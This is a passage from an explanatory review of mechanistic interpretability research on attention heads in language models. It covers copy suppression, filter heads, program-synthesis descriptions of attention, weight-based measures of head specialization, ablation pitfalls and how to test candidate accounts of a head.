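More detailed explanations can predict particular failures. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' account of entity binding predicts that the positional mechanism will be least reliable in the middle of a long list. Knowing only that a model "retrieves the person who goes with the item" gives us no reason to expect mistakes.

But researchers can also find failures without looking inside a model. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes experiments in which a model could decode text written in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding it. Holtzman and Tan argue that prompts are often the better tool for studying complex behaviour, just as we might learn more about intelligent aliens by playing cards with them than by dissecting them. Barez and colleagues give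 another reason to study such behaviour at a higher level. Most methods for finding circuits explain one token at a time, so it remains difficult to trace a behaviour that develops over a long answer.

Editing a model requires detail about where a mechanism is. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may correctly identify an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris but miss other components that do the same job. Changing only that MLP might then leave the behaviour unchanged. The account can still be general. Zheng and Shi found better heads to remove by searching across many relations than by searching within one, though the broader search still had to identify particular heads.

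Rare behaviour is the strongest reason to keep details. If a model does something dangerous on one input in 10,000, omitting this from an explanation lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs by at most 0.01 percentage points, so a comparison of accuracy and simplicity would favour the omission. Averages can also hide common effects, such as head 10.7's gains and losses on individual tokens. Researchers could measure error on the inputs that matter, as Gauderis and colleagues do, but they would first have to know which inputs those are.

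### Does the right level depend on what we want to predict?

Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation suits the goals of the people who use it. On this view, the right level of abstraction depends on what they need to predict. This standard could rule out very little, because one can defend almost any explanation afterwards by naming a purpose it happens to serve.

The best level of abstraction may depend on what an explanation is meant to predict. To test this view, researchers can choose the prediction, the inputs and the acceptable error before they compare explanations, then prefer the simplest explanation that meets this standard. If the view is right, different predictions should sometimes favour different explanations of the same network.

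In modular addition, the right level of abstraction depends on what researchers want to predict. To predict which sums will fail when only one circle remains, they need to know whether the network behaves like the clock or the pizza. They can estimate how many frequencies it needs for a modulus of 4,999 without that detail, knowing only that it adds up waves that peak at the right answer.

Some choices between explanations, however, do not depend on the purpose. Copy suppression is a better description of head 10.7 than "negative name mover" for predicting its behaviour on names, repeated sequences and ordinary text. A gap in an explanation also matters even when the goal is modest. Researchers who claim that a head detects predictions still have to explain how it does so or say that they do not know.

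The rule is hardest to apply when people want to know whether a model will ever do something unexpected. They cannot list the relevant inputs in advance, so they cannot tell which details are safe to ignore. It then makes sense to keep the evidence about individual weights and components alongside the general account, because researchers cannot recover those details from a summary later.

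## How can researchers search for the more general account?

The discovery of copy suppression suggests a procedure for finding other general accounts. Each of the following steps guards against a mistake that has already misled someone:

1. Observe the component on broad text, not only on the task where somebody found it. On a narrow task, two rules can predict the same behaviour, as they did for head 10.7 on IOI.
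2. Read its weights. Any sample of sentences leaves out some inputs, but the QK and OV circuits can be tested on every token in the vocabulary.
3. State one rule that covers every observation, precisely enough that it could turn out to be wrong. Fuzzy induction lacked this precision.
4. Remove everything the component does except what the rule describes, as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7. A rule can be true of a head but explain little of its effect.
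5. Test the rule on tasks that played no part in forming it. Otherwise it may only summarise the cases that suggested it.

Steps 4 and 5 need controls. When ablating heads for one role, researchers should leave intact those that also score highly for a rival role, as Yin and Steinhardt did. If the account covers a whole circuit, they should extract the circuit several times and test each connection.

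### Making a rule precise enough to test

One way to make a rule precise is to write it as a computer program. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, gave a language model a summary of where a head attends in simple children's stories. The language model then wrote a Python function to predict the head's attention from the text alone. They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention weights:

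overlap = sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights

The sums run over all pairs of tokens. If a head divides its attention over three tokens as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54.

For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 Small, the best program was written for a different head. Choosing from the whole library of programs raised the average overlap from 0.46 to 0.61. Some of this gain comes from having more programs to choose from, but the gain also suggests that many heads follow similar rules. Researchers could therefore check a new head against existing rules before inventing a new one.

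Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads' attention with the programs' predictions, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. With programs from the wrong category, replacing only 5–10% of the heads raised it by more than 1,000%. On six question-answering benchmarks, the models lost little accuracy with 30–40% of their heads replaced.

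The benchmark result is weaker than it looks, because deleting the heads often did as little harm as replacing them with programs. In GPT-2 Small, the two interventions had nearly the same effect until about half the heads had been replaced or deleted. Many of the easiest heads to describe attend mainly to the first token and contribute little. A program also describes only where a head attends, not what it writes.

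A head may also need more than one rule. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, split each head's QK circuit into pairs of directions:

attention score = sum over i of λᵢ · (qᵢ · h₁) · (kᵢ · h₂)

Here h₁ is the vector at the current position, h₂ is the vector at the position it might attend to, and λᵢ is the strength of the i-th pair. Each pair works like a rule that makes a token with feature q attend to tokens with feature k. In Llama 3.2 1B, one pair in a layer-11 head directed attention from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween", and setting that pair's λ to zero weakened the attention. Other directions in the same head responded to locations, so labeling it a "Halloween head" would have left out part of what it does.

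Cho and colleagues had a language model describe these directions. They warn that a description's good score does not show that the direction is meaningful, because the method can produce plausible descriptions even of random directions. Changing the weights, as they did for the pumpkin example, gives better evidence.

### Filter heads

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, searched for generality mainly by testing transfer. They studied how Llama 3.3 70B picks an item from a list, as in "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen. Find the fruit." They proposed that certain attention heads, which they called filter heads, form a query representing the condition "is a fruit". The query matches the key of any item that meets the condition, so the head attends to "Peach".

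To test this, they moved the condition between prompts:

1. Run the model on a prompt that asks for a fruit, and save the head's query at the last token.
2. Run it on a different list that contains both a fruit and a vehicle, with a question asking for the vehicle.
3. Repeat the second run with the saved query in place of the head's own. If the query represents "is a fruit", the head should now attend to the fruit in the new list.

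Patching a single head often didn't change the answer, partly because other heads compensated. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore used 1,024 examples to learn which small set of heads worked best together. They selected heads by their effect on the answer rather than by where they attended. They found 79 heads, less than 2% of the total, for the task of picking one object by its category.

They then patched these 79 heads on other examples and counted how often the model ranked the fruit above every other item in the new list. This happened 86.3% of the time. The same heads also worked for conditions that had played no part in the search:

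| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% |

The query also worked when the second prompt used another language or list format. It still worked 80% of the time when it came from a list with no fruit in it, which suggests that it carried the condition rather than the answer "Peach". Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model choose a fruit or a vehicle 65% of the time, which would be surprising if each query represented a particular word.

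Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested the keys, the other half of the mechanism. After inserting the "fruit" query, they swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases, as expected if the keys carry the items' meanings.

### Which list tasks share the filter heads?

The searches covered six tasks and returned a separate set of heads for each. Sen Sharma and colleagues removed each set by forcing the last token to attend only to the start of the text. They used prompts that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy without any removal was 100%:

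| Task | Heads found | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Pick its letter in a multiple-choice question | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Pick the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Pick the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

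The 79 heads transferred to the other three selection tasks with success rates of at least 70%. Heads from the multiple-choice task transferred less well, perhaps because choosing a letter is simpler than producing the item. The heads found for counting partly worked for selection, but the heads found for selection failed at counting. Counting may therefore use part of the same mechanism along with other, unidentified steps. The heads for detecting a match worked poorly even on their own task, so the model probably has another way to detect matches.

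The queries for picking the first or last match transferred poorly to other tasks, even though the heads transferred well. These queries probably combine the condition with the instruction about which match to choose.

The most informative failure came from putting the question before the list, which cut the success rate of patching to nearly zero, although the model answered such prompts just as accurately. With the question first, the model can check each item as it reads it and mark the matches. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the items' vectors with vectors for the same words in neutral text, which removed any marks. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last. When they moved the mark to a wrong item, the model tended to choose that item.

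The model thus has at least two ways to filter a list. They are equivalent at Marr's computational level, but they use different components at different times. A study that always put the question before the list, or always after it, would have missed this. Filter heads support a general account of how the model selects items by meaning when the question comes last, but not of list processing as a whole.

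Sen Sharma and colleagues also ran their test on the 79 strongest heads of other known types. It succeeded 0.2% of the time with function-vector heads and 8% with concept induction heads. This comparison somewhat favours filter heads, because the test moves queries, while researchers identify the other types by their outputs. But it does show that the strongest heads of those types do not carry the condition in their queries.

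### Finding roles without choosing a task

Every search described so far starts with a task, which limits what it can find. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, instead computes one number, ρ, from a head's weights. It applies to models with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys so that attention can depend on the distance between tokens:

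ρ = average over distances d of ‖P(d)‖² / ‖G‖²

G is the part of the QK circuit that compares content, P(d) is the change that the rotation makes at distance d, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The distances are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the context length. A head with ρ = 0 cannot take any of these distances into account.

Induction heads match content wherever it occurs, so they should have a low ρ. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and the induction score ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were among the heads with the lowest ρ, but in Mistral-7B this group was the lowest 30%, or about 300 heads.

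The measure can therefore shorten a search but cannot identify a head's role. Bento emphasises that ρ measures a head's capability rather than its actual behaviour. Filter heads also seem to match meaning largely regardless of position, so they would probably have a low ρ too. Since ρ ignores the OV circuit, it cannot distinguish a head that copies a token from one that suppresses it. The measure does not apply to head 10.7 because GPT-2 does not use rotary encoding.

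Researchers can also start from a head's activations. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, measured how many directions a head's output spans across many inputs, and summed this over training. In a small model trained six times, a different set of heads learned to retrieve a code word each time, and the measure identified the right set without labels. In models with about a billion parameters, however, the highest-ranked heads were mostly general-purpose ones in the first layers. Xu therefore treats the measure as a first filter, to be followed by checking where the heads attend and ablating them.

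*Mechanistic Data Attribution* traces a head's role to the training examples that strengthened it. The researchers first choose a score for the role, such as prefix matching for induction heads. They then use gradients of the head's own weights to estimate how much each training example raised or lowered that score. The most influential examples for induction heads were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and meaningless repeated strings.

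They checked these estimates by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, made induction heads form later, and repeating those examples made the heads form earlier. Removing or repeating random examples had no such effect. In the smallest model, induction heads shared many influential examples with each other but far fewer with other heads. Such overlap could help researchers judge whether two heads have a common role.

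But the method cannot discover an unknown role, because researchers have to define the score first. If they had scored head 10.7 on how much it suppresses the right name, the method would have found the training examples behind that narrow behavior. The method also counts only an example's direct effect on the head, so an example that mainly improves the previous-token head, on which the induction head depends, could seem unimportant.

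### Heads that attend to the right place but do not matter

Many searches pick out heads by where they attend. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this practice on four tasks in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. For each task, Xu selected heads with the expected attention patterns, removed them, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. On IOI, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

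| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Heads that attend like name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads that attend like S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different kind of head mattered most in each model. In Pythia, heads with the attention pattern of name movers even seemed to make the model slightly worse.

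In a test of variable binding, a model read where two people live and had to give the city of one of them. When Xu removed the five Pythia heads that attended most selectively to the right city, accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text and only secondarily to the city. Xu then excluded such heads from the search, and removing the heads selected instead lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where some of the excluded heads helped produce the right answer. Xu therefore recommends removing heads one at a time as well as in groups.

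Xu uses the outcomes to sort heads into main causes, secondary causes, correlates, interferers and heads with no effect. A head's label can depend on which other heads are intact. Xu calls Pythia's apparent name movers correlates because removing them alone did no harm. But removing the S-inhibition heads lowered performance by 33 points, and removing both groups lowered it by 53. The apparent name movers may therefore contribute when the S-inhibition heads are missing, as backup heads do.

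The apparent importance of a set of heads also depends on the measure used. In OLMo, removing the heads for a task about later dates lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but reduced the average logit advantage of the right answers by 1.98. Xu also states that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same main cause with an effect of similar size. This seems a little too strong, since previous-token heads mattered most for variable binding in both OLMo and OLMoE, with losses of 32 and 38 points. But the study gives good reason to use attention patterns to find candidate heads, not to prove what those heads do.

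### What makes a finding generalise?

Xu's results also raise the question of what one should expect to carry over from one model to another. Trott distinguishes five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

| Kind of correspondence | What the two models share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Developmental | When the components appear in training |
| Positional | Which layers they are in |
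| Relational | How they connect to other components |
| Configurational | A similar structure in the weights or activations |

Only the first is necessary for two components to count as doing the same thing, but the others can strengthen the case. They can also give different results, as timing and position did in Trott's study of previous-token attention. Bento's ρ could be a test of the last kind, because it detected a similar property in the weights of induction heads in four models.

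Trott also suggests two signs that a mechanism is likely to recur. It should work on the units the model itself processes, in a way that helps predict the next token, and its simple operation should extend to more abstract cases. Induction heads clearly meet the first criterion, but whether they meet the second depends on how far fuzzy induction holds. Filter heads do well on the second, since one operation handles both fruits and professions. However, "filtering" is a concept borrowed from programming, so it is less obvious that training would produce the same heads in other models.

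These criteria help researchers choose what to study, but do not determine what their evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, address this with a ladder of three kinds of claim from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- Association: a head attends to the fruit when the model answers correctly.
- Intervention: changing the head's query changes the answer, on average, over the prompts tested.
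- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, the answer would have been different without the head.

Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish another. A successful intervention, for example, does not show that a mechanism is the only one, as the second way of filtering lists illustrates. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which quantity they are measuring, which interventions they allow, and which rival explanations would give the same results. Researchers who make claims about new prompts or models also need to explain why the effect should carry over to them.

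A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The study inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so this is not a count of false claims.

Counterfactual claims may be easier to test in neural networks than in most sciences, because researchers can run exactly the same prompt again without a given attention head. They still have to decide what to hold fixed, which is difficult because other components can compensate for the missing head (self-repair) and hide its usual effect.

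### A plan for an unexplained head

Suppose a head in the middle layers attends to the fruit when a prompt asks which item in a list is a fruit, and nobody knows why. A researcher would first run it on ordinary text and examine its QK and OV circuits, which might suggest further candidates. The next step is to decide what would refute each one:

| Candidate account | Test | Result that would refute it |
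|---|---|---|
| It has no effect on the answer | Remove it while holding later components fixed, and compare with random heads from the same layer | Removing it changes the answer's logit much more |
| Literal induction | Use a prompt in which no token before the fruit occurs again | It still attends to the fruit |
| Position in the list | Copy its query from a prompt where the fruit is second to one where the fruit is fourth | It attends to the fourth item |
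| Filtering | Copy its query to a new list with a question about vehicles | It still attends to the vehicle and not to the fruit |
| Function vector | Copy its output to a new list with a different fruit | It raises the logit of the old fruit but not of the new one |
| Copy suppression | Remove the earlier layers' prediction of the fruit from its input | Its attention to the fruit does not change |

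Before running the tests, the researcher should decide how large an effect must be to count, and should average the results over many prompts, since a single head may have only a small effect.

If the filtering explanation still holds, the rule might be "attend to the items that meet the condition in the question, and raise their logits". The researcher would then restrict the head to this rule and measure how much of its effect remains, both on lists and on ordinary text. New tests should include rhymes, counting and questions that come before the list, where the known filter heads failed. Failing these tests would narrow the rule but would not refute it for ordinary selection. If the restricted head keeps its effect on lists but loses most of it on ordinary text, the head probably has another function, and the researcher should start again with the text that the rule does not explain.
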